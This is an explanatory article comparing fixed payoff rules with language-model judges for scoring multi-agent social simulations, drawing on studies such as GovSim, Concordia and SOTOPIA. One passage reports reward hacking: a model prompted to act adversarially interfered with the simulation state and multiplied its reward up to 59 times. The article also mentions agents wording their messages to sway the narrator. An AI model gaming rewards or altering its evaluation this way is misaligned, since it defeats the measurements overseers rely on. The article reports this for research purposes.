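# Language-model scoring versus fixed payoff rules in generative social simulations

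## What does it mean to score a simulated society?

A generative social simulation uses language models to play people who interact with one another. Each agent has a name, a backstory and usually some goals. It writes what it wants to do in ordinary prose and receives a prose description of what happened. Often another language model runs the world around the agents. Researchers build these simulations to study how social norms form, to generate stories, and to test how well AI agents bargain, keep promises or share a resource.

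Testing requires numbers, but the simulation produces text. There are two basic ways to turn that text into scores. A designer can write a *fixed payoff rule* (a function that maps recorded actions or states to each agent's score) before the run. Alternatively, a language model, the *judge*, can read the *transcript* (the stored text of the episode) and a *rubric* (written instructions and a scale), then return a *model-judged score*.

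In older simulations, the meaning of a score was hardly in question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how agents in classic agent-based models followed hand-coded rules and exchanged abstract information instead of sentences. Robert Axelrod's 1986 finding that norms and cooperation can emerge among self-interested agents, one of the field's best-known results, comes from that tradition. When agents choose from a short list of moves, the program that carries out the moves can also add up the points. If agents can write anything, however, a scorer must first interpret what they did.

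### One step of the simulation

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library whose design comes from tabletop games like Dungeons and Dragons. In those games, one participant, the game master, describes the world to the players and decides whether their actions succeed. In Concordia, a software component also called the game master does this using a language model.

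A step starts when the game master sends an agent its latest observations and prompts it for its next action. The agent replies with an attempt, such as "Alex makes breakfast". The game master then assembles an account of the world (who is where, who owns what), prompts its language model to generate the result of the attempt, and stores that result as an *event statement*. It sends observations only to the agents who would have noticed the event. In the paper's notation, the event is a sample, e ~ p(· | f(z), a), where a is the attempt, z is the game master's account of the world, f turns that account into a prompt, and p is the language model. The same attempt can therefore succeed in one run and fail in the next, regardless of how the outcome is scored afterwards.

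Vezhnevets and colleagues use ordinary Python code, rather than prose, to track quantities such as money, possessions and votes, which they call "grounded variables". In an economic simulation, the game master can refuse a payment larger than the payer's balance. The designer can also ask an agent for a number or a choice from a list instead of a free-form reply. Both methods make scoring easier, because a coin balance or a choice from a list needs much less interpretation than a paragraph.

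*Orchestrated Reality* (2026), which describes a system for playable game worlds, divides the work more finely. When a player walks into a tavern, the model returns a few lines of narrative and a structured proposal to change the player's position. Code then checks that the proposal has a valid form, that the player may move their own character, and that the rules let anyone enter a tavern without a skill check. The stored state of the world changes only after those checks.

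### A fruit sale

In an invented example, a seller has a fruit that cost 2 coins, and a buyer can resell it for 5. They haggle in free text. If they agree on a price p, a simple payoff rule gives the seller p − 2 and the buyer 5 − p. A sale at 3 coins gives the seller a *payoff* of 1 and the buyer a payoff of 2, for a *total surplus* of 3. Without a sale, both get 0.

Any price between 2 and 5 leaves both of them better off than no sale, but within that range one can gain a coin only if the other loses it. This makes the haggle a *mixed-motive situation*. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) places these situations between games of pure common interest, where whatever raises one agent's payoff raises everyone's, and games of pure conflict, where one agent's gain always comes with another's loss. Cooperation is possible in all of these games except those of pure conflict, which the paper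 argues are rare.

Small changes to a payoff table can move a situation along that range. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates job negotiations over salary and starting date. In the high-stakes version, every possible agreement is worth 8,400 points in total, so a candidate and a manager who agree are only dividing a fixed sum. In the low-stakes version, the starting date is worth at most 800 points to the candidate instead of 2,400, so the total varies with the date, from 6,800 to 8,400. A candidate who accepts the latest date instead of the earliest loses 800 points, while the manager gains 2,400. If the manager then raises the salary by one step, which transfers 1,500 points to the candidate, both are better off.

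Suppose the buyer and seller at the fruit stall have a friendly talk and part without a sale. The payoff rule gives each of them 0. A judge told to rate each agent's "success" from 0 to 10 might well give the seller a 5 for being courteous, refusing to sell at a loss and leaving open the chance of a later sale. The judge could do this without misreading the conversation, because "success" is broader than "coins gained", and a rubric that doesn't define it makes it easy to give credit for manner.

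Something close to this has happened in a real simulation. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) analysed a contest for Concordia agents, in part by having a language model write short summaries of the agents' behaviour. In one summary, the model described Ivy Mossheart, a fruit haggler who never reached a deal, as having "strong interpersonal skills and cooperative intent". The summary did not include a score, but a judge would have had the same dialogue to go on.

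### What happened, and how well it went

The fruit sale also involves two tasks that are easy to confuse. The game master determines whether a sale took place and at what price, and a scorer determines what the sale was worth to each side. Strictly, only the second task is scoring. A designer can assign the two tasks to different pieces of software, but one component may do both. In Smith and colleagues' overview of their contest, for example, the game master resolves events and computes the scores.

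A fixed payoff rule removes the language model from the valuation of events, but the model still determines which events occurred unless code checks those too. Suppose the seller writes "I hand over the fruit and take the three coins" when the buyer has agreed to nothing. If the game master narrates a completed sale, the rule assigns payoffs of 1 and 2, and its arithmetic is correct.

### From transcript to ranking

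After the episode ends, *action mapping* turns its free text into actions or quantities that a payoff rule accepts. The rule then produces a score for each agent. Analysts can combine those scores to summarise how the group did, or compare one agent's scores across many episodes and rank it against its rivals. A judge that scores the transcript directly replaces action mapping and the payoff rule with a single step.

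*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament that used a language model for only one step of the scoring. In each game, one agent had $100 and instructions to keep as much as possible, and a second agent tried to talk it into giving. Fifteen agents played 1,049 games. After each reply from the agent holding the money, a judge model recorded any explicit dollar commitment, or zero if the reply was ambiguous, and the program updated the balance. The outcome was the share of the $100 that changed hands. The researchers also gave each agent an Elo rating for each role, a chess rating that changes after every game by an amount that depends on the opponent's strength.

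The judge in this design only extracts amounts from the text and does not decide their value, which keeps its errors small. Two readings of the same reply agreed on 98.4% of 8,882 turns, and a third reading settled the rest. On 60 randomly drawn turns, the judge's amounts differed from those of human annotators by 22 cents on average, while the two humans differed from each other by 10 cents. The judging model, grok-4.1-fast, was also one of the fifteen contestants, and it gave away less than any other holder. A human can check a dollar figure against the text, which leaves much less room for favouritism than if the judge were scoring bargaining skill.

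The model can also do more of the scoring. In *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), a test of how agents handle private information in conversation, the judge receives the full transcript and a table of who knew what and who was allowed to share it. The judge fills in a structured form, and code computes the scores from it. This is *hybrid scoring*, in which a model extracts the facts and a formula assigns values to them. Two of the paper's authors checked the judge's decisions on 30 transcripts and put its accuracy at 94.7%. These facts are harder to extract than a dollar amount because the judge has to recognise when an agent has disclosed something.

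How much of the scoring a designer gives to a language model tends to depend on what the agents produce. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a collection of multi-agent scenarios in which a model judge scores 224 legal tasks against a rubric, while 48 tasks on customer records are scored with deterministic checks and 83 tasks set in a growing company with database queries. Fixed checks suit customer records because a record either holds the right entry or doesn't, whereas a legal memo is prose and can be good in many ways.

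### Individual scores and the good of the group

An agent's own score is a poor measure of whether the group did well. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* distinguishes an individual perspective, concerned with one agent's goals, from a planner's perspective, concerned with the *welfare* of the whole population. A *cooperation metric* takes the planner's perspective and measures how much of the possible joint gain the agents achieved. Two examples are the fraction of fruit haggles that end in a sale and the total surplus.

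If we extend the invented example, individual payoff and total surplus can rank the same two sellers differently. Seller A closes six haggles out of ten at 3 coins each, for a profit of 6 coins. Seller B holds out for 4 coins and closes only four out of ten, for a profit of 8. B ranks first on individual payoff, but A ranks first on total surplus, with 18 coins against 12. Both rankings are scored correctly, so part of any dispute over a ranking may be about what the organisers chose to add up.

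There is also no single notion of group welfare. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) contrasts the sum of all agents' rewards with the reward of the worst-off agent, a standard it takes from the philosopher John Rawls. A fruit sale at 4.9 coins has the same sum as a sale at 3, but the worse-off party gains 0.1 coins instead of 1. Because the sum misses this difference, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also reports an equality measure, which is 0 when one agent takes everything and 1 when all agents receive the same amount.

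Studies with language-model agents have added metrics suited to their own settings. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) has agents draw on a shared pool and counts how many of twelve rounds the pool survives. It also records how much of the pool a dominant agent takes, because total over-use does not show who was responsible. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) measures how often agents answer requests for help truthfully, and separately how often they finish a task once they hold everything it needs. The second measure matters because an agent that is willing to help can still lower group output by failing at its own work.

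All of these metrics are sums, shares and counts over logged actions. If a judge supplies the numbers instead, its scoring habits affect the metric, and adding scores across agents becomes harder to justify. Adding the seller's 1 coin to the buyer's 2 already assumes that a coin is worth the same to both, while adding a judged 6 for one agent to a judged 7 for another assumes that the judge's points are the same size for both, which a rubric seldom gives much reason to believe. Smith and colleagues' formal protocol avoids comparing welfare between agents by using scenarios in which the designers know beforehand what counts as cooperation. It scores the focal agent, the one under evaluation, by the proportion of agents who play jointly cooperative strategies. Comparisons across scenarios need another adjustment because coins from a market and wages from a strike have different units. The contest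 analysis rescales each raw score to a range from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values possible in that scenario.

### Why both kinds of scorer exist

*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas et al., 2025) adapts a typology of role-playing gamers to sort the people who build these simulations into three groups by purpose. An *Evaluationist* wants to find out which AI system performs better and needs a fair test with clear measures of success. A *Dramatist* wants a good story. A *Simulationist* wants a faithful model of some real social process that runs from its starting conditions without anyone manipulating the result.

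Payoff rules suit the Evaluationist best, at least where the designer knows what the agents are competing for. The Simulationist often has no payoffs to use. As the 2023 Concordia paper points out, game theory requires a modeller to know or assume at the outset how individual actions combine into incentives, and generative simulation drops that requirement. This frees researchers to study how gossip spreads or how a norm takes hold without specifying payoffs, but anyone who later asks which agent did best must either write a payoff rule or have a judge read the transcript. The Dramatist needs to measure the quality of the story, which no payoff rule records.

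A single project can include some scenarios with fixed payoffs and others without them. Cohen and colleagues had a points table for their job negotiations, but not for scenarios such as one where an AI sales agent had a motive to hide that a product did not suit the customer. In those scenarios, an evaluator model rated how far the agent had achieved its goals.

In Concordia, a scorer can combine fixed rules with a language model's judgment. The framework's components combine Python code with calls to a language model, and in the 2025 paper Vezhnevets and colleagues describe designers coding the features they know how to code and leaving others in the same environment to the game master's model. The harder constraint is that a scenario built for one purpose serves the others less well. The paper's example is a game master that resolves events for narrative satisfaction and so undermines physical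 consistency. Such a game master might let the fruit sale collapse at the last moment because that makes a better scene. The payoff rule would then return 0 for both agents, and an Evaluationist would record a failure to bargain.

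## How do fixed payoff rules turn free text into scores, and what do they miss?

A fixed payoff rule has the form πᵢ = Fᵢ(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), where a₁ to aₙ are the actions of the n agents and πᵢ is the payoff of agent i. Each payoff can depend on everyone's actions, so the rule can express that one agent's choice helps or harms another. But agents in a generative simulation write prose, and the function accepts only the kinds of action its designer planned for.

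### The common forms of rule

When two agents each choose between two moves, the designer can list the scores for every case in a *payoff matrix*. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent either cooperates or defects. In the usual version, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent always scores more by defecting, whatever the other one does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

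Ten agents with two moves each have 1,024 possible combinations of moves, too many to write out by hand, so designers often let payoffs depend only on k, the number of agents who cooperate. In a *public-goods game*, each contributor pays a cost c, and every agent receives a benefit b for each contribution, including its own. A contributor gets bk − c and a non-contributor gets bk. If b is less than c, an agent loses by contributing, but the group as a whole gains as long as nb is more than c, where n is the number of agents.

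In a *threshold game*, agents get the benefit only if enough of them cooperate. Suppose five villagers can repair a flood wall before a storm. Each villager who works loses 4 points. If at least three work, the wall holds and each of the five gets 10 points. Otherwise, the wall fails and nobody gets the 10 points.

| Workers | Payoff of each worker | Payoff of each non-worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
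| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | −8 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 38 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 34 |
| 5 | 6 | – | 30 |

A villager who expects exactly two others to work gains 6 points by joining them. One who expects three others to work does better by staying home, with 10 points instead of 6. The total surplus is highest with exactly three workers, because a fourth or fifth gives up 4 points without adding protection. The total surplus is therefore lower at a cooperation rate of 100% than at 60%.

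In bargaining, as in the fruit sale, the seller's payoff is the price minus the cost, and the buyer's is the value minus the price. The price cancels out when the two payoffs are added, so the total surplus depends only on whether a sale happens. For negotiations over several issues, designers usually give each party a private number of points for every option, and a party's payoff is the sum of its points for the options in the final deal.

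Other rules measure how much of a shared resource each agent took, how much is left, or how many rounds passed before it ran out.

### What four systems record and compute

Concordia includes a game-theoretic game master for scenes with a payoff function, which the designer supplies to map joint actions to scores. The game master records each agent's choice, and the function returns everyone's score. The flood-wall table could serve as such a function. What the agents said before choosing stays in the transcript but is not an input to the score.

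*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately submits the amount it wants to catch. The program carries out all the catches at once and publishes them, and the agents then discuss whatever they like. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. An agent's payoff is its total catch over at most twelve months.

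Code then computes several group measures from the catches. *Survival time* is the number of months for which the stock stays above 5 tons, and *survival rate* is the share of runs that last all twelve months. *Efficiency* compares the total catch with the largest sustainable one. The agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake, because the other 50 double back to 100, so the sustainable total over a year is 600 tons. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they catch 100 tons, or 20 each, and their efficiency is 100/600, or 16.7%. Several of the 2024 models had exactly these results. GPT-4o was the best of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tested, with an average survival time of 9.3 months and 55% efficiency.

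*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, in which 76 teams entered 944 agents to play four text games. One was a five-round prisoner's dilemma with three players. In each round, the players exchange free-text messages and then submit "cooperate" or "defect" separately for each opponent. The program scores every pair with the matrix above and adds up the points. At the end, the player with the most points, or each player tied for the most, gets a reward of +1, and everyone else gets −1.

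The last conversion, from point totals to +1 or −1, discards most of the information about cooperation. If all three players always cooperate, each earns 6 points a round and finishes with 30. If all three always defect, each finishes with 10. Both games end in a three-way tie for first place, so every player gets +1. If they cooperate until the last round and one player then defects against both others, the defector wins by 34 points to 27 and the others get −1. Researchers studying cooperation in this game therefore need the recorded moves.

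*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) adapts a board game about trade. Agents own converters that turn some resources into others, negotiate with one another in free text, and bid in sealed auctions for long-term assets. An agent's score is the value of what it holds at the end, V = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where r is the quantity of each resource and w is its fixed weight. For example, an agent with four units of weight 1 and two of weight 3 scores 10. Agents can say anything, but a trade happens only when both sides confirm a structured proposal and the program has checked that each side owns what it is offering.

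### From prose to an action

All four systems depend on action mapping. Suppose a villager called Dora writes, "I told Tom I'd help with the wall, and I will if he turns up." To score her, a program has to:

1. separate what Dora does from what she thinks, promises or reports;
2. assign the act to one of the actions that the rule accepts, here "work" or "stay home";
3. check that the act is possible, for example that an agent who pays 5 coins has 5 coins;
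4. deal with a message that yields no valid action, by asking again, substituting a default or ending the game;
5. combine everyone's actions and apply the payoff function.

The usual way to make scoring easy is to let agents talk freely and then ask for a decision in a fixed format, as MINDGAMES and SidConArena do. Dora then has to pick "work" or "stay home", so nobody needs to interpret her answer. But she can't make a conditional offer when she decides, even though that is a sensible way to cooperate with someone unreliable.

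Even with a fixed list of options, the agent and the designer may understand an option differently. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), six models played a dilemma told as a story about partners in crime, with an instruction to be either cooperative or selfish. One of them, Qwen3 235B, cooperated 7.2% of the time under the cooperative instruction and 79.8% of the time under the selfish one. The paper's most likely explanation is that "cooperate" could mean helping one's partner or helping the police, and that this model took it to mean helping the police. If so, the rule scored every move correctly according to its label, but the labels meant the opposite of what the model intended.

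Fixed formats also make bargaining scores depend partly on how well a model follows formatting instructions. In a negotiation benchmark that Abdelnabi and colleagues published in 2024, six parties bargain over a building project. Each agent writes its private notes and its public answer in a single reply, with markers to separate them. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, could not extract a deal in 60% of their runs with the smallest model they tried, in part because it used asterisks instead of the required markers. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, found that when a model left out a marker, the program showed its private notes to the other parties, and the benchmark counted this as the model leaking secrets. Most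 of the leaks in their runs happened this way.

The way a program handles invalid messages can change the measured cooperation rate. In the MINDGAMES dilemma, the program replaces every invalid decision with "cooperate". If agents cooperate in 40% of their valid decisions and 10% of all decisions are invalid, the measured rate is 0.9 × 40% + 10% = 46%. The organisers recorded no errors in the 1,012 dilemma games of the final stage, which they acknowledge is partly an artefact of the replacement. Other games in the competition treat errors much more harshly. In Codenames, a word game for two teams, a team that gives an illegal clue loses at once.

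The alternative is to accept free text for the decision as well and have a language model assign it to an action. Dora can then make her conditional offer, but the model may misread it, and the main attraction of fixed payoff rules was avoiding such errors. Even small error rates accumulate across villagers. If a model reads each villager correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it reads all five correctly in only 77% of episodes.

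How much an error matters depends on the payoff rule. Suppose two villagers worked and the model wrongly records Dora as the third. The recorded total jumps from −8 to 38, and even the villagers who stayed in bed gain 10 points each. In a linear public-goods game, the same mistake would change each other agent's payoff by only b. So designers need more accurate action mapping with a threshold rule than with a linear one, especially for episodes that end near the threshold.

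### Cooperation that is not on the list

Suppose Dora lends the workers her cart and they finish in half the time. The flood-wall rule allows only two actions, and lending a cart isn't one of them, so the program records her as staying home. She gets 10 points if the wall holds, the same as a neighbour who did nothing, and the cooperation rate goes down.

Feng and colleagues list several things that the SidConArena benchmark does not model, including non-binding promises, conditional agreements, deferred compensation, reputation and strategic betrayal. An agent can promise a favour for next turn in exchange for goods now, but the program does not enforce the promise. Keeping or breaking it affects the score only through the trades that follow.

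One reply is that cooperation that matters will eventually affect what the rule measures. GovSim partly supports this. Agents earn no fish for what they say in the monthly discussion, but when Piatti and colleagues compared runs with and without discussion, agents who could talk overused the resource 21% less. Their talk affected later catches, which the rule counted. This works less well in a game with a single decision, or when the help goes to something outside the measured resource. If Dora's cart saves her neighbours half a day's work, but the rule deducts a fixed 4 points for working, the saving doesn't change anyone's payoff.

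Designers can also extend the list. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), for instance, adds executable self-governance to a GovSim commons. But designers have to make each extension before the run, and they often use free-text agents because nobody knows what the agents will come up with.

Ignoring talk also has an advantage, because agents that converse well can still make bad trades. In one SidConArena trade, GPT-4o mini gave three units of a resource, worth 3 points in total, for one "Ship" worth 1 point, and assessed the deal as highly favourable. In another, an agent held a scarce item that several others wanted and accepted the first offer as reasonable, without asking for more or waiting for a second bid. Feng and colleagues describe the agents' general style as passive and overly polite. The payoff rule counts what the agent gave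 away, whereas someone reading only the conversation might think these negotiations went smoothly.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

An agent may also find a way to score well that the designer did not intend, which machine-learning researchers call *reward hacking*. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write programs to control ten agents in two simple grid worlds. In one, Cleanup, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point for cleaning the river, and apples grow only when the river is clean enough. After each attempt, the model was given its program's score and wrote a better one. Gallego found no evidence of reward hacking in these ordinary runs.

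In a separate test, Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to behave adversarially. It found five ways to interfere with the simulation instead of playing the game better, and raised the reward by up to 59 times. The measures of group welfare also improved. Researchers often add such measures as a safeguard, expecting that cheating on one number will show up in another. This does not work if the agent can alter the state that the code uses to compute all of them.

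A defender of fixed rules can fairly call this a software security problem. The model could change the simulation because its programs had access to it, and an agent that only submits text has no such access. But in a generative simulation, another language model may write part of the state as text, and an agent can try to influence that text through its wording, like the fruit seller who narrates a sale that nobody agreed to.

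A score can measure the wrong skill even when no agent cheats. In the six-party negotiation benchmark, each party has points for every option on five issues and a minimum total it will accept. A deal succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the two that hold a veto. García and colleagues gave one agent the public description of the game and asked it to propose a deal without hearing from anyone. With GPT-4o mini, this lone agent succeeded in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 8 of 10 for the full negotiation.

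The ten runs suggest that talking added little, though they are too few to show that it made things worse. The description names parties such as the "Environmental League", whose aims are easy to guess. The other agents also never vote, because the program accepts a deal on behalf of any party that reaches its minimum. García and colleagues conclude that the benchmark mostly tests whether a model can infer a compromise from the set-up and follow the required format, which would be a problem even if the payoff arithmetic were flawless.

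### Writing the rule and getting it right

The same benchmark shows how much work a payoff rule can take. Its creators set the points and minimums by hand, and the parties' choices combine into 720 possible deals. New stories are easier to produce because a language model can write them. But when Carrasco Pollo and colleagues generated ten new games with the original prompt, all ten were about construction projects, like the original five. They got more variety by removing words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt. Varying the points is harder because the numbers have to fit the story. For example, a designer who sets an environmental group's points for pollution to zero has changed what the group wants.

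The code may also implement a different rule from the paper's. In the original paper, a deal had to exceed each party's minimum, but the code also accepted deals that equalled it. According to the prompt, the lead negotiator would receive a 10-point bonus for a unanimous deal, but the scoring script lowered that party's minimum by 10 points in every case, which made success easier. When the lead negotiator failed to make a valid final proposal, the script used the negotiator's last valid proposal, which inflated the success rate. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues say that these bugs do not invalidate the original results but could mislead people who test weaker models.

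Even counting the acceptable deals was difficult. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues count 55 in the base game, while García and colleagues count 77 after fixing a bug in the code that analyses the games.

GovSim's formula for *over-usage* is similarly ambiguous. It measures the percentage of individual catches that exceed a sustainable threshold, which the paper defines as the amount that can come out of the lake without shrinking next month's stock. For a full lake, that is 50 tons. If five agents take 20 tons each, they empty the lake, but over-usage is 0% because no single catch exceeds 50 tons. A prompt quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) warns agents about what happens if everyone takes more than the threshold, which makes sense only if the threshold is a limit per person. That limit would be 10 tons, and over-usage would be 100%. The designers probably intended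 the per-person version, but someone who implemented the printed formula literally would get 0%.

These mistakes are embarrassing, but other people can find them. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues could point to the faulty lines, correct them and run the benchmark again. This is an advantage of writing the rule as code, but it applies only if researchers publish the code and someone reads it.

Correct code does not guarantee a fair comparison between models either. In the base game, Mistral-Small and Qwen2.5-72B perform about equally well, reaching acceptable final deals in 80% and 85% of runs. Mistral-Small leads 40% to 30% in the benchmark's Game 2, but in Game 3 it never succeeds, while Qwen2.5-72B succeeds 80% of the time. The prompt also matters, because one that suits one model can put another at a serious disadvantage. GPT-4o mini's success rate in the base game varied from 5% to 65% depending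 on which reasoning steps the prompt included, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80% and 95%. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap in Game 3 and the variation in GPT-4o mini's results are large.

An agent's score can also depend on how badly its opponents malfunction. In Secret Mafia, a MINDGAMES game of hidden roles and accusations, the top-ranked agent in the small-model division made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but at least one of its opponents made an error in 129 of them. Its high rank may be due as much to surviving other agents' failures as to skill at deception. The organisers suggest reading a ranking this way when more than about 30% of games contain an error and games that end early typically do so before half their expected length.

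### Adding payoffs together

A *welfare function* combines the payoffs of a group's members into a single score. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues compare three welfare functions. *Utilitarian* welfare is the sum of the payoffs, *egalitarian* welfare is the payoff of the worst-off member, and *Nash* welfare is the product of the payoffs.

Utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare can each rank a different deal highest. Suppose three agents can choose among a deal that gives them 10, 10 and 1 points, a deal that gives them 8, 7 and 4, and a deal that gives them 5 each. The sums are 21, 19 and 15, so utilitarian welfare is highest under the first deal. The products are 100, 224 and 125, so Nash welfare is highest under the second. The lowest payoffs are 1, 4 and 5, so egalitarian welfare is highest under the third.

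Doubling all of one agent's payoffs doubles every product, so ranking deals by product gives the same order as before, whereas ranking them by sum may not. This makes the product useful when there is no good reason to think that one agent's points are worth as much as another's. But a single payoff of zero makes the whole product zero, and negative payoffs make it meaningless.

The choice doesn't always matter. In the negotiation runs that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues examined, the egalitarian and Nash measures mostly followed the same pattern as the sum. The choice may have mattered more in an exploratory Concordia study by Dizaji (2024), *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*. When the game master's goal was equality, agents seemed to build the most houses under the most collectivist system of government. When its goal was productivity, they seemed to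 build the most under the most libertarian one. Because the game master runs the simulated world, its goal could have changed what happened as well as how the outcome was valued.

A single score can also hide why a group did badly. Gallego notes that in Cleanup, total reward rises with the number of cleaners up to a point and then falls. A low total can mean too few cleaners, so that pollution stops the apples from growing, or too many, so that cleaning reduces reward by more than the extra apples add. These problems need opposite remedies, and other measures can distinguish them. Too little cleaning leads to low sustainability (agents collect their rewards early, before the apples run out), while too much leads to low equality. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was given these measures along with the average reward, its programs reached an efficiency of 2.75, compared with 1.79 when it was given the reward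 alone.

The extra measures also need careful reading. In GovSim, Llama-3-70B scored 90.7% on equality and Claude 3 Opus scored 91.4%. But the Llama agents divided the resource evenly while destroying it in the first month, whereas the Claude agents kept it going for 6.9 months on average. Piatti and colleagues report several measures because they think no single one can describe the state of such a game.

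Equality scores can also fall below 0, the minimum readers might expect, when some payoffs are negative. Both Gallego and Piatti et al. calculate equality by subtracting from 1 a measure of the differences between agents relative to their total payoff, so perfect equality gives 1. But two agents with payoffs of 3 and −2 have an equality of −1.5, because the difference between them is large relative to their total of 1. In Cleanup, where agents lose points for cleaning, some of Gallego's runs went as low as −15.9.

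### The same payoffs, a different society

Even when the actions are unambiguous, the code is correct and the payoffs never change, the results can depend on details unrelated to the situation under study.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Every agent's description said it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff. The researchers changed only the layout of this description, using a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table of labels and values, and ran each version 30 times. When two gpt-5.2 agents played each other, those with the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with the paragraph.

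Against a fixed opponent that always cooperates, agents with the table earned 2.00 points per round more than agents with the paragraph. Cooperating with this opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2.00 is the largest gap the rules allow. So in practically every round, the agents with the table must have defected and the agents with the paragraph must have cooperated.

The effect also varied widely between models. The gap in cooperation between two agents of the same kind was about 77 points for claude-haiku-4-5, 36 points for gemini-2.5-flash and only 1 point for deepseek-v3.2. A researcher who tested only deepseek-v3.2 would have concluded that layout didn't matter. Describing the game in moral terms made agents more cooperative, but changing how the prompt presented the history of play mostly shifted cooperation by less than 10 points.

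The scale of the payoffs in the prompt can affect how agents behave, even though multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the strategic situation unchanged. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, how much agents with cooperative instructions differed from agents with selfish ones depended on that scale.

The results differed because the agents made different moves, not because of a scoring error. The payoff rule gave the same score to the same moves every time. This makes the step from actions to scores repeatable, but a finding about cooperation also depends on the steps before it. Even if a study reported its cooperation rate to three decimal places and every score was independently reproduced, the rate could still mostly reflect the effect of bullet points.

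Defenders of fixed rules can fairly reply that this sensitivity comes from the agents, so switching to a model judge would not remove it. Fixed scoring also made the experiment easy to interpret. If a language model had rated how cooperative the agents were, part of the 76-point gap might have come from the judge reacting to a different writing style. Ye and colleagues could rule that out because they counted recorded moves.

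They also agree with the objection that every scientific method is sensitive to something, but reply that other fields have developed routine checks for their own sensitivities, such as repeating an analysis under many reasonable choices, while research with simulated societies mostly hasn't. Running every variation on every model would be too expensive for most laboratories, so they propose matching the checks to the claim. A study that only suggests a hypothesis needs a few checks, and one that recommends a policy needs many more. For a claim about why agents cooperate, they would start by checking the layout of the agents' descriptions and the wording of the game, since those had the largest effects.

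## How does a language model judge success from a narrative, and do people agree with it?

A language-model judge can give Dora credit for her cart even if the designer hadn't thought of it, because it reads what she did and doesn't need a list of allowed actions. But its score also depends on how much of the episode it is given, how its instructions define success, and how a program turns its answer into a number.

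*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) describes the best-documented case, a simulation in which two agents play characters with private goals. In one episode, a seller wants $610 for a phone and a buyer wants to pay $454, and neither knows the other's target. Over at most 20 turns, the agents can talk, gesture, take physical actions or leave. GPT-4 then reads the episode and rates each agent.

### From transcript to number

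To rate whether an agent reached its goal or kept its secret, a judge must be given both the goal and the secret, so it has more information than either agent. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 240 scenes from the television series *Friends* and also gives its judges the agents' inner thoughts along with the dialogue. The thoughts help a judge distinguish a deliberate concession from a blunder, but they could also lead it to reward a clever plan that affected no one else in the scene. A designer could instead give the judge only a summary, which takes less compute to process. But if the summary omits a promise made in turn 3, the judge can't detect that the agent broke it in turn 15.

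In their rubric for goal completion, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 restate the agent's goals, analyse how far the agent had achieved them, and then give a whole number from 0 (minimal achievement) to 10 (complete achievement). GPT-4 put the analysis and the number in separate fields so that a program could extract the number. Researchers can check the analysis, but a model can write a sensible analysis and then give a number that doesn't follow from it.

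Small details in the wording of rating instructions can affect scores a lot. Zhou and colleagues told their human raters to give 0 if an agent had not achieved its goal, but to give a positive rating if it had made an effort or partly succeeded. Under that guidance, a fruit seller who haggled hard but sold nothing should get a positive rating, while the payoff rule gives 0.

A rubric also has to cover cases where the question doesn't apply. *Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates 25 agents whose emotions carry over from one conversation to the next. Its judges rated empathy from 0 to 10 and were told to give a purely practical conversation a neutral score, such as 5. The same scale assigns 3 to 5 to agents who notice an emotion but respond superficially or inappropriately. An average empathy score of 5 could therefore come from an agent who responded poorly to other people's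 feelings or from one who had only practical conversations.

Finally, somebody has to decide how to combine the judge's answers. Wan and colleagues' judges don't give numbers at all. Each of three models labels a task "achieved", "partially achieved" or "not achieved", and the majority label stands. The score is then

Score = 100 × (2A + 0.5P) / 2N,

where A is the number of achieved tasks, P the number of partially achieved ones and N the total. A partial success is worth a quarter of a full one. An agent with four achieved tasks, four partial ones and two failures gets 50. If a partial success counted for half, which seems equally reasonable, the same labels would give 60.

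### The seven scales of SOTOPIA

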